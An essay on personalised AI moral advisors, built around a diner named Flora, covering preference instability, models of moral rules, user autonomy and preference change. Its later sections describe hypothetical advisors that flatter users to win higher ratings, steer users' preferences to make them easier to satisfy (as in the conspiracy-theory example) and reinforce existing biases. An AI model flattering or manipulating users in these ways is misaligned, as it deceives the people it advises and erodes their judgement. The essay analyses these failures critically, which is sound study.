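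The effect of noise depended on its source. If Flora always gives animal welfare the same weight but sometimes misjudges which dish scores higher, the Bayesian method can average out her errors. If the weight itself changes each time she answers, clever questions help little because there is no fixed weight to find.

These simulations are only weak evidence against an advisor that asks Flora five questions about lunch, since it would never reach a twentieth question. They matter more for long questionnaires and for advisors that question the same person for months. The simulated people were much simpler than real ones, who may break all three assumptions at once. Keswani and colleagues say a proper test would have people answer both active and random questions, which would be slow and expensive.

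### Asking people the same question again

The best evidence on how far real people break these assumptions comes from hypothetical choices about which of two patients should get a kidney transplant. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make 60 of these choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, the patient descriptions covered years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

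Three of the pairs were easy, and almost everyone chose the same patient. On these, the 52 participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Some participants chose each patient about equally often, and only five gave the same answers throughout. People also change their answers to moral questions that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgement about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

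The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared what the models predicted for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed about 80% of the time. Even a simulated participant who followed fixed rules perfectly scored only 89%, because each session had so few answers. Models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, but these models were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had much more data. The small gap between 80% and 73% therefore makes people look less consistent than they are.

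*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with eight features and up to five sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

The people who changed most were also harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median by the steadiness of their answers and of their fitted models. When each person had their own model, its error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people in the less steady half on both measures than for people in the steadier half on both. For the less steady group, predictions generally got worse the more questions they had answered since the model was trained. A single language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only five points, but it predicted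 every group less accurately than the individual models did.

Largely the same team ran this follow-up, so it isn't an independent replication. The participants in both studies were laypeople with nothing at stake, and people may be steadier about choices they make every day, such as lunch. The figures may also overstate how steady people are, because those who stayed in the larger study were probably more conscientious than those who left. Of the 1,227 people who passed its attention checks, only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five, even though they were paid.

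### Error, indecision or a new view?

When Flora changes her answer, the advisor's response should depend on why she changed it, just as it does when an entry in the user model stops working. If one answer was a slip, the advisor should discard it. If she is undecided, it should record that and treat neither answer as settled. If she worked out what she thought while answering, it should rely on her later answers.

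Suppose the advisor offers Flora the same choice of beef or quinoa six times. If she picks quinoa five times and beef once, the beef answer looks like a slip. If she keeps switching, she seems undecided. If she picks beef twice and then quinoa four times, she seems to have formed a view along the way. But six answers are too few to be sure. If she tossed a coin each time, there would be a 10 in 64 chance, or about 16%, that she would switch exactly once and appear to have made up her mind.

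Simple slips don't seem to explain much of the instability. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm every choice, and participants went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. Some may have clicked through a confirmation message they had seen hundreds of times. But participants generally weren't rushing when they gave an unusual answer. On one controversial pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't.

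Indecision fits the results better. In both studies, people changed their answers more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Random noise would produce the same pattern, although *Moral Change or Noise?* takes it as evidence that the changes weren't just random noise. Under the logistic rule used earlier, a person with a fixed preference and a fixed reliability also reverses her choice more often when two options have similar scores.

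Interviews give more direct evidence. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues had 20 Americans talk through three kidney decisions. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted to know more about the patients. If people fill in missing facts differently each time, their answers can change even when their values don't. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also draws on interviews with 20 people, who each answered three questions. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs on two or more questions.

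Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds as they explained themselves. One first said that a patient's weekly working hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant.

If answers changed only because of slips or random choices, the time between sessions wouldn't matter, while a real change in preferences should make distant sessions differ more than neighbouring ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models from more distant sessions did agree less, but the correlation was only −0.12. Participants with steady answers also came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and looked for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone, even over several sessions.

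### A rule with an exception

A model of the wrong form can fail to capture a person's moral preferences even if they never waver. Suppose Flora never eats meat except when her grandmother has cooked it. At both the restaurant and her grandmother's house, she can choose between chicken, which scores 8 out of 10 for taste, and a vegetable dish, which scores 5.

A weighted sum can represent "never eats meat" if the penalty for meat is large enough. With a penalty of 11 points, no meat dish can outscore a meatless one. The chicken scores −3 and the vegetables 5, so the advisor correctly recommends the vegetables to Flora at the restaurant. But it also recommends them at her grandmother's, where she would eat the chicken.

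Adding a bonus for her grandmother's cooking doesn't help. Her grandmother made both dishes, so both get the bonus and the chicken stays 8 points behind. Reducing the penalty to less than 3 would give the right advice at her grandmother's and the wrong advice at the restaurant. No choice of weights works in both places. The model needs a term that applies only when two conditions hold together:

score = taste − 11*m* + 11*mg*

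Here *m* is 1 if the dish contains meat and *g* is 1 if her grandmother cooked it, and each is 0 otherwise. The grandmother's chicken now scores 8, more than the vegetables, while the restaurant's chicken still scores −3.

Even this model will fail if the advisor learns only from restaurant orders. In those, *g* is always 0, which makes the last term 0, so the model fits the orders equally well whether that term's weight is 11 or 0. The advisor could predict a thousand restaurant orders perfectly and still tell Flora to refuse her grandmother's chicken. Active learning may not uncover the mistake either. An advisor using the simple weighted sum would be as confident in its predictions for her grandmother's house as for the restaurant, so it wouldn't ask about meals at her grandmother's. Random questions would eventually include one of those meals, as long as the designer had put them on the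 list.

Many people in the kidney interviews used rules that a weighted sum would miss. Half of them applied thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. One thought losing a parent was so terrible for a child that it made no difference whether a patient had one child or two. Another compared the years of life each patient would gain, and considered their dependents only if the years were close. Two others counted a patient's children only if the children, or the patient, were young. Many participants said assigning weights best described their method, but when asked, they could say only which features mattered more, not their exact weights.

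### Better models and better questions

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that can represent such rules. The model first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or turning a number of children into a yes or no, and then combines the edited features to make a choice. One feature can affect how the model edits another, so the model could ignore meat when Flora's grandmother is the cook. Cousins and colleagues report that such models predict kidney decisions at least as well as earlier ones. This is promising, but a model can predict people's choices without reproducing their reasoning.

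Richer models usually need more answers. With five features, the advisor must learn five weights for a weighted sum, or 15 if the model also has a term for every pair of features. If the number of questions rose in proportion, a 60-question session would grow to 180 questions. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took an average of 8.5 seconds to answer each repeated pair. At that pace, the longer session would take about 25 minutes instead of eight and a half. A designer can reduce the number of questions by assuming that most pairs of features don't interact, but the advisor must still see at least one meal at the grandmother's. Keswani and colleagues say that choosing questions efficiently for such a broad model, while coping with noise and unstable preferences, is still an open problem.

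Asking Flora for her reasons could be much faster. "I don't eat meat, but I'd never refuse my grandmother's cooking" takes five seconds to say and gives the advisor a rule that her restaurant orders would never reveal. The advisor could apply rules like this first, then use weights to choose among the remaining dishes. The interview study suggests a similar combination, since nobody could list enough rules to cover every moral situation.

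Full interviews take far more time than surveys. The researchers paid each participant at least $20, with a bonus if the interview ran beyond 45 minutes. In that time, someone could answer about 300 survey questions at 8.5 seconds each. The researchers therefore suggest combining surveys with shorter discussions. Flora's advisor could do something similar by asking "Why?" only when an answer differed from its prediction. But people may leave out considerations that influenced them. Explaining a choice can also change it, as it did for four of the 20 people interviewed, so an advisor that asks for reasons may influence the preferences it is trying to learn.

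The advisor could also let Flora say that she can't decide. "I can't decide" takes no longer to say than "beef", and it is more accurate than a forced choice if she is torn. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studied indecision in kidney choices because earlier work had focused on strict preferences. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* argues that keeping information about indecision gives a more faithful picture of the person.

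The advisor may then need to ask one more question to find out what she means. If Flora finds the two dishes equally good, a free coffee with the quinoa should be enough to make her choose it. If she is torn between her concern for animals and her wish to share a dish with a friend, the coffee probably won't be enough. In the first case the advisor can pick either dish, while in the second it might give her more information or leave the choice to her. When other people bear the consequences, the choice matters even if the user is truly indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that two patients will care which of them gets a kidney even if the person choosing doesn't.

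Finally, the advisor could let Flora revise her earlier answers. A confirmation message adds a click per question and catches only mistakes she notices immediately. Repeating questions later catches more mistakes but leaves less time for new questions. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, repeated pairs made up 12 of the 60 questions in each session. A designer could also ignore the first few answers, assuming that people are still making up their minds. But if Flora's views were settled from the start, dropping the first 10 of 30 answers would waste a third of her effort.

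Seeing only the answers that conflict could take Flora less effort. If she chose the vegetables on Tuesday and the chicken on Friday, the advisor could show her both answers and ask a single question about which one she stands by. She can say whether she made a mistake, changed her mind or still can't decide. She might also stand by both because the circumstances differed, for example if she was at her grandmother's on Friday.

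## Does tailored advice leave the user's judgement their own?

Asking Flora which of two conflicting answers she stands by influences her a little, because it implies that she ought to choose. Recommending the quinoa influences her more, as advice is supposed to. The quinoa might suit her values perfectly without her knowing why, and people who disagree about moral advisors often disagree about how much this matters for her autonomy.

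### Applying the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that an advisor can enhance users' autonomy by applying the users' own principles more consistently than they can. A shopper who cares about animals may want free-range eggs but have no time to check which ones are, so she goes by the picture on the box. Giubilini and Savulescu cite research showing that a restaurant's name, the colour of its sign and the wording of its menu can mislead people who want to eat healthily or ethically.

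Their proposal is most appealing when compared with having no advisor. If Flora orders "farmhouse chicken" because the name suggests the bird was well treated, the menu's wording has influenced her choice more than her own values have. An advisor that knew how the farm kept its chickens could correct this without telling her what to value. Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, this is what you ought to do", and she could reject it. It could also rank the other dishes by how well they met her standards.

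Giubilini and Savulescu count even unwelcome advice as a benefit. Suppose a user says she is a utilitarian, meaning that she judges actions by the total good they do, and the advisor tells her to give half her income to charity. She might decide that this is her duty, choose to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism asks too much. Someone who has adjusted her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together has reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The advice has made the user examine her values, which she might not have done if she had heard what she expected.

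### Questioning the user instead

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think such an advisor leaves its user too passive. Once Flora has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject each recommendation. She never needs to understand how her values led to it, so if the advisor stopped working, she might decide no better than before she had it. She may also become less willing to question her values once a machine she considers reliable has recommended decisions that follow from them.

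They propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, who questioned people's beliefs without supplying his own answers. The user gives the first answer and makes the final decision, and the assistant tests her reasoning in between. If Flora says she'll have the beef because local meat is better for the climate, the assistant could ask for her evidence. If she refuses the chicken because chickens suffer, it could ask whether the same reason applies to cattle. It could also ask what she means by "humane", describe philosophers' arguments about eating animals, or warn her that she is too hungry to think clearly.

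One of the older teaching programs that Lara and Deckers describe worked similarly. It presented the real case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned patient who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. The program periodically asked them whether doctors should respect his wish, then gave them information and perspectives that might change their minds. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) goes further, arguing that AI could be better than human teachers at improving people morally only if it strengthened their capacity to decide reflectively.

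The objection about passivity is weaker when the user lacks facts than when she lacks a settled moral principle. In one of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples, a person wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin end up. She loses very little by letting an advisor tell her which bin to use, because knowing about plastics wouldn't make her a better moral thinker. But if Flora wants to know how much a cow's suffering should count against her own pleasure, she has no settled principle for the advisor to apply, so an advisor that answered would be doing part of her moral thinking for her. The Socratic assistant suits that question better, provided she has time for it.

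Lara and Deckers's assistant isn't neutral, though. They want a system that starts without the designer's or the user's values, but theirs assumes that people should be consistent. They acknowledge that someone who denies that consistency is good makes no logical error, so the assistant starts with at least one value. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that any Socratic system could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions it asks. If an assistant questioned Flora closely about the beef but not about the quinoa, it would in effect be recommending the quinoa.

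### Outside influences and missing reasons

The same problem affects every kind of advisor. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no advisor can be fully personalised, because other people design, build and sell it. They choose which options it considers and how it presents them, and even the order of the options can affect a person's reasoning. Some may also want to steer users for commercial or political reasons. The system might change Flora's values without anyone intending it, or keep them from developing as they otherwise would have.

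Giubilini and Savulescu would give the advisor some values that don't come from the user. A panel of experts would choose "moral filters", such as a rule that the advisor never recommends killing or stealing. Without filters, an advisor that applied its user's values would help a cruel person to be cruel more consistently. But even sensible filters can block reasonable choices. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a filter against racial discrimination, which might conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses.

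O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a user could ever adequately confirm that an advisor was following her values. Liu and colleagues add that Flora needs to know what good moral advice looks like before she can recognise it, and that she would then hardly need the advisor. This second point goes too far, because people can often recognise a good argument that they couldn't have thought of, just as they can recognise the answer to a crossword clue. The first is harder to dismiss, because Flora can examine the argument she receives but not the ones the advisor left out.

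Flora's friends also influence what she eats, and nobody thinks she should avoid eating with them to protect her autonomy. But she knows which of them is a vegan and can allow for it. She is less likely to know if a designer has put the plant-based dishes at the top of every list. The designer's decision would also affect all the advisor's users at once, many more people than one friend can persuade at a meal.

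O'Neill and colleagues' other objection is that a user may follow advice without understanding the reasons for it. Suppose Flora's values do favour eating the chicken her grandmother cooked. If she eats it only because the advisor recommended it, without seeing that this would show respect for her grandmother's efforts, her action might not be a moral one. They draw on the philosopher Philip Nickel, who holds that acting morally requires understanding the moral claims involved. Flora would also be no better prepared for the next such meal.

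A utilitarian could reply that Flora's grandmother is just as pleased either way, and Liu and colleagues accept that moral advisors are least controversial on this view. But even a utilitarian should care about the next meal if Flora may have to face it without the advisor. O'Neill and colleagues accept that relying on another person's moral advice may sometimes be fine, for instance when little is at stake or the two people share values. They suspect that relying on a machine is different, partly because nobody can hold a machine responsible for its advice.

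In their 2022 chapter, they worried that a moral advisor would be too complex to explain its recommendations in terms people could use. Current language models give reasons fluently, although Lang points out that these may differ sharply from the process that produced the answer. This is a serious problem for anyone checking the system for bias, but it matters less for Flora's own understanding. "Your grandmother spent all morning cooking this" is a good reason to eat the chicken even if it played no part in the advisor's calculation, as long as it is true and Flora finds it convincing. She could still end up with a distorted view if the advisor gave her four true reasons for eating the chicken and none against.

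### How people respond to advice

Liu and colleagues doubt that people would use a moral advisor in the way philosophers expect. They cite Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with the mother who lives only for him. He already has some idea of what a priest would say, so he partly chooses the answer when he chooses whom to ask. Flora could likewise pick an advisor known to be relaxed about meat, or reword her question until it said she could have the beef.

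People also tend to accept information that fits their views and find fault with information that doesn't, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite evidence of it in people's beliefs about climate change, evolution and refugees, and report that education doesn't reduce it. They also cite studies in which people's willingness to act on an AI system's judgement depended on whether it agreed with their existing moral and political intuitions. If people treat moral advisors the same way, they are most likely to ignore the unwelcome advice that Giubilini and Savulescu hope will prompt reflection. But these studies are only indirect evidence, since people may treat advice based on their own stated principles differently from a single verdict from an unfamiliar system.

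An advisor that learned from these reactions could make matters worse. Suppose it starts by suggesting beef and quinoa equally often, and Flora accepts 90% of the beef suggestions and 40% of the quinoa ones. Each month, it divides its suggestions in proportion to how many of each dish she accepted the month before. By the fourth month, 92% of its suggestions are for beef, and she accepts 86% of them overall, up from 65% at the start. Flora's preferences haven't changed, but the advisor now seems much better at its job, and it has nearly stopped suggesting the dish she might have wanted help to choose. Liu and colleagues call such advice "self-reinforcing cheerleading" and fear that it could amplify users' existing moral failings.

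The opposite danger is that users accept whatever the advisor recommends. Lara and Deckers worry about moral deskilling, in which people get worse at moral judgement because they stop practising it. Lang cites research on automation bias, the tendency to give machines more authority than they deserve, and thinks it may extend to what a machine tells people about their own values. Liu and colleagues also take deskilling seriously, but point out that people can reject advice, ignore it or ask someone else.

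Both dangers could affect the same person. Flora might resist advice about beef, where she knows what she wants, but accept whatever the advisor says about whether fish suffer, a question she has barely considered. The advisor's influence would then be greatest where her own views were weakest. The kidney studies showed that many people's moral views are far from settled.

### Which of Flora's values should the advisor serve?

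An advisor that applies "Flora's own values" has to decide which values those are. Lang imagines an advisor that keeps one model of its user as she is and another of her aspirational self, the person she would like to be. When she asks for advice, it recommends whatever it expects to bring her closer to that aspirational self. Suppose Flora eats beef every Friday, but the second model represents her as a vegetarian. On Friday, the advisor reminds her that her aspirational self is a vegetarian, and she replies that she doesn't see herself as one at all.

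Flora's reply could mean that the advisor was wrong about her from the start, which is the familiar problem of inference, or that she has since changed her mind, which is the problem of drift. Her wording may show which, since "I never wanted that" suggests a mistake and "I don't want that any more" suggests a change. But the advisor may also be right about her, and she may be disowning her aspiration because the beef smells good. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. In that case, she could sincerely say either sentence, and the advisor would make its model less accurate by accepting her correction.

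Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these competing versions of a person the Anchoring Problem. An advisor can "drop anchor" and keep to the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she says she values now. Dropping anchor would hold Flora to last month's resolution even if she had good reasons for abandoning it, while chasing the horizon would treat every lapse as a new set of values. Aspirations may not help much, since people's ideas of who they want to be are often incomplete, unrealistic or contradictory.

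Even a careful listener can have trouble telling a lapse from a change of mind. Lang returns to the utilitarian who gives up her theory after the advisor tells her to donate more than she can bear. She may have discovered that utilitarianism is too demanding to be true, or she may still believe it but find it too hard to live by, and call it false to excuse herself. She would probably say much the same thing in both cases.

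Lang suggests that the advisor should usually, but not always, support the view the user endorses when she deliberates. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wrong to do so. An advisor that supported Huck's considered judgement would have urged him to give Jim up. An apparent lapse can be the first sign of better values that the person cannot yet defend.

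### Arguing it out with the advisor

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the advisor each have to justify what they say about her values. If Flora says that she no longer wants to be a vegetarian, the advisor might reply that she said this before her last three beef lunches and regretted all of them. She could then explain what is different now. The more sudden, important and poorly explained the change, the more explanation the advisor should ask for. Flora can still have the beef, but the advisor doesn't revise its model of her values until she has given it enough reason. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the advisor waits for more evidence.

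Co-reasoning is a sensible compromise. Lang discusses the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's objection that a personalised model tries to predict what a person has to decide for herself. Co-reasoning answers this by leaving the decision with Flora. It also produces the reasons that O'Neill and colleagues fear users will lack. Lang argues for the method but hasn't tested it, and the argument leaves some practical problems unsolved.

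The most obvious drawback is effort. Lang's sample conversation with the disillusioned utilitarian has about half a dozen questions, including what she was thinking and feeling when she got the advice and whether she has met such demands before. If Flora took 30 seconds to answer each of six questions, the conversation would last three minutes. One such conversation a week would take her 2.6 hours a year, while confirming one entry in her user model each week would take less than nine minutes a year. Flora would also have most of these conversations when she was about to do something the advisor had doubts about, which is when she would least want them.

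Co-reasoning also favours people who are good at explaining themselves. A philosophy student could fluently defend a passing whim, while someone who has really changed might be able to say only that the old aspiration no longer feels like hers. Lang recognises this and leaves advisors for people with little self-insight, or little capacity for long discussions, to future work. Feelings are also an uncertain guide, as Huck's guilt about helping Jim shows. Lang treats a sense of having betrayed one's integrity as evidence of akrasia, though not proof, but guilt can outlast the belief that caused it.

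Waiting may take less effort than arguing. Suppose the advisor puts the probability that Flora has really changed at 0.3, and asks her one short question after breakfast the next day, when there's no beef in sight. If she has changed, she stands by what she said with probability 0.9, and if it was only weakness, with probability 0.2. If she takes it back, the probability of a real change falls to 0.05. If she stands by it, the probability rises to 0.66, and the same answer on another morning would raise it to 0.90 if the two answers were independent. Each question would take her a few seconds. It wouldn't help her understand why she had changed, so the longer conversation is still worth having about a value that affects much of her life.

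### When flattery gets the higher rating

An advisor that questions Flora's excuses will sometimes annoy her, and she may give it a low rating even if she is later glad of its advice. Suppose she has resolved to eat less beef, and asks on Friday whether it would be all right to have it just this once. The advisor has two possible replies:

| Reply | Her rating at the table | Her judgement a week later |
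|---|---|---|
| "You've been so thoughtful about this. You deserve it." | 9 | 3 |
| "You told me you'd regret it. I'd have the quinoa, but it's up to you." | 6 | 8 |

An advisor trained to earn high ratings will choose the first reply and leave her five points worse off by her own later judgement. This is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell people what they want to hear, and it can arise without anyone designing the system to flatter. Talebirad and colleagues point out that training on ratings instead of later judgements is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone starts to optimise it. The rating may have been a fair guide to good advice until the advisor learned how to raise it without giving better advice.

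A designer could count both judgements, giving the later one a weight of *k* and the rating a weight of 1 − *k*. The flattering reply then scores 9 − 6*k* and the candid one scores 6 + 2*k*, so the candid reply scores higher when *k* is above 0.375. But Flora can rate a reply with one tap, while the later judgement requires her to remember the conversation and think about what followed. If she gave nine ratings for every later judgement and the designer pooled them with equal weight, *k* would be 0.1 and the flattering reply would score higher.

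A user's later judgement isn't always the right standard for advice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. He would be unhappy living as a poet, though, and would wish the assistant hadn't encouraged him. But if it didn't encourage him, it would be ignoring his greatest ambition.

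### Changing the user to fit the advice

The advisor may also influence the user's later judgement. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing a user's worries about health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. It therefore calms Alice's fears and helps her order fast food, and she ends up content. If asked then, she would approve of what the assistant had done, although she would have been horrified when she made the original request.

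To show why ordinary training can reward this, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of decisions over time so that the user's preferences can change and the system's actions can change them. The designer then has to choose which preferences score each action. One option is to use the preferences that the user has at that moment:

total score = Σ *R*(action at time *t*, judged by her preferences at time *t*).

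In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him *n* of them scores 100(*n* − 2) in total. A system that plans only one step ahead will leave Bob alone. One that plans ten steps ahead can expect 800 points for converting him into a user who is easier to satisfy, so it will show him the theories despite his initial dislike. They say that recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time implicitly use this kind of score.

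Planning less far ahead helps in Bob's case, but Carroll and colleagues warn that it can create incentives for other kinds of influence. The other remedy is to judge every action by the preferences the user had at the start. A system that did this would never turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if he was already one when they met, it would work to keep him one. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might likewise encourage the unhealthy thoughts he endorsed then, even if he would have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

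Scoring by current preferences is close to Lang's strategy of chasing the horizon, and scoring by initial preferences is close to his strategy of dropping anchor. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change, including one that allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either still rewarded undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

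No formula based on these scores alone is likely to solve the problem, because good and bad influences can produce the same scores. Suppose an advisor persuades Flora to watch a film about factory farming. She hates the first one, scoring it −100, but it changes her outlook, and she is then grateful for every film that follows. Her scores are the same as Bob's, but many people would call this education. Carroll and colleagues accept that the structure of a problem may not reveal which influences are legitimate. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

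An advisor that changes its user can also appear to understand her better. Suppose Flora at first orders beef at half her lunches, in no detectable pattern, so predicting "beef" every day is right 50% of the time. The advisor recommends beef daily, and after some months she orders it nine times out of ten. The same prediction is now right 90% of the time, although the advisor has learned nothing about her original preferences. Her ratings of its advice may also have risen, because she now likes what it recommends.

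Lang describes a more direct way for this to happen. A user who thinks the advisor knows her better than she knows herself may believe a false claim about herself and then make it true. If the advisor tells Flora that she isn't the vegetarian type, she may stop trying to be vegetarian.

If the advisor's accuracy dropped sharply on days when it suggested nothing, its suggestions must have been producing many of the choices it predicted. But this test would miss a lasting change, because if Flora had come to prefer beef, she would order it unprompted. To detect a lasting change, researchers would need to give the advisor to some people at random and see whether their preferences moved away from those of similar people without it.

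### Does knowing the user better help?

Greater accuracy should solve some of these problems. Lang expects an advisor to make fewer mistakes about a user's values as it gets more and better data about her. An advisor with a record of Flora's regrets after her last three beef lunches can also challenge her excuse for a fourth more convincingly than one without that record. It can also give reasons she already accepts, so she is more likely to understand its advice and less likely to follow it blindly.

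The same knowledge makes for better flattery. An advisor that knows Flora well can tell which excuse she will believe and when she is most likely to want one. The following invented scores add two replies from an advisor that knows nothing about her to the two from before:

| Reply | Her rating at the table | Her judgement a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Generic flattery | 7 | 4 |
| Tailored flattery | 9 | 3 |
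| Generic candour | 5 | 6 |
| Tailored candour | 6 | 8 |

If the advisor aims for high ratings, it will flatter her either way, and knowing her better lowers her later judgement from 4 to 3. If it aims for her later judgement, it will be candid either way, and knowing her better raises that judgement from 6 to 8. In this example, more information makes the advisor more effective at whatever it aims for, so the designer has to get the aim right first.

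These invented scores are not evidence. Liu and colleagues rely on studies of how people respond to information and to AI verdicts, Lang on research about trust in machines, and Carroll and colleagues on mathematical examples. None of this work isolates the effect of an advisor knowing its user better. Researchers could measure that effect by giving several advisors the same aim but different amounts of information about their users. They could then compare how far the users' views moved and how many users still endorsed the change months later.

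Greater accuracy could also increase dependence. Flora would soon learn to check an advisor that gave bad advice at one lunch in three, but if it did so at one lunch in fifty, she would have little reason to keep checking and would get less practice at deciding for herself. Liu and colleagues point out that a good human mentor knows when to step back, while an advisor that is always available may make it harder for people to develop their own judgement. The advisor could make fewer recommendations as Flora became better at explaining her choices, but she would then use it less, and a company that measured success by use would have little reason to build it that way.
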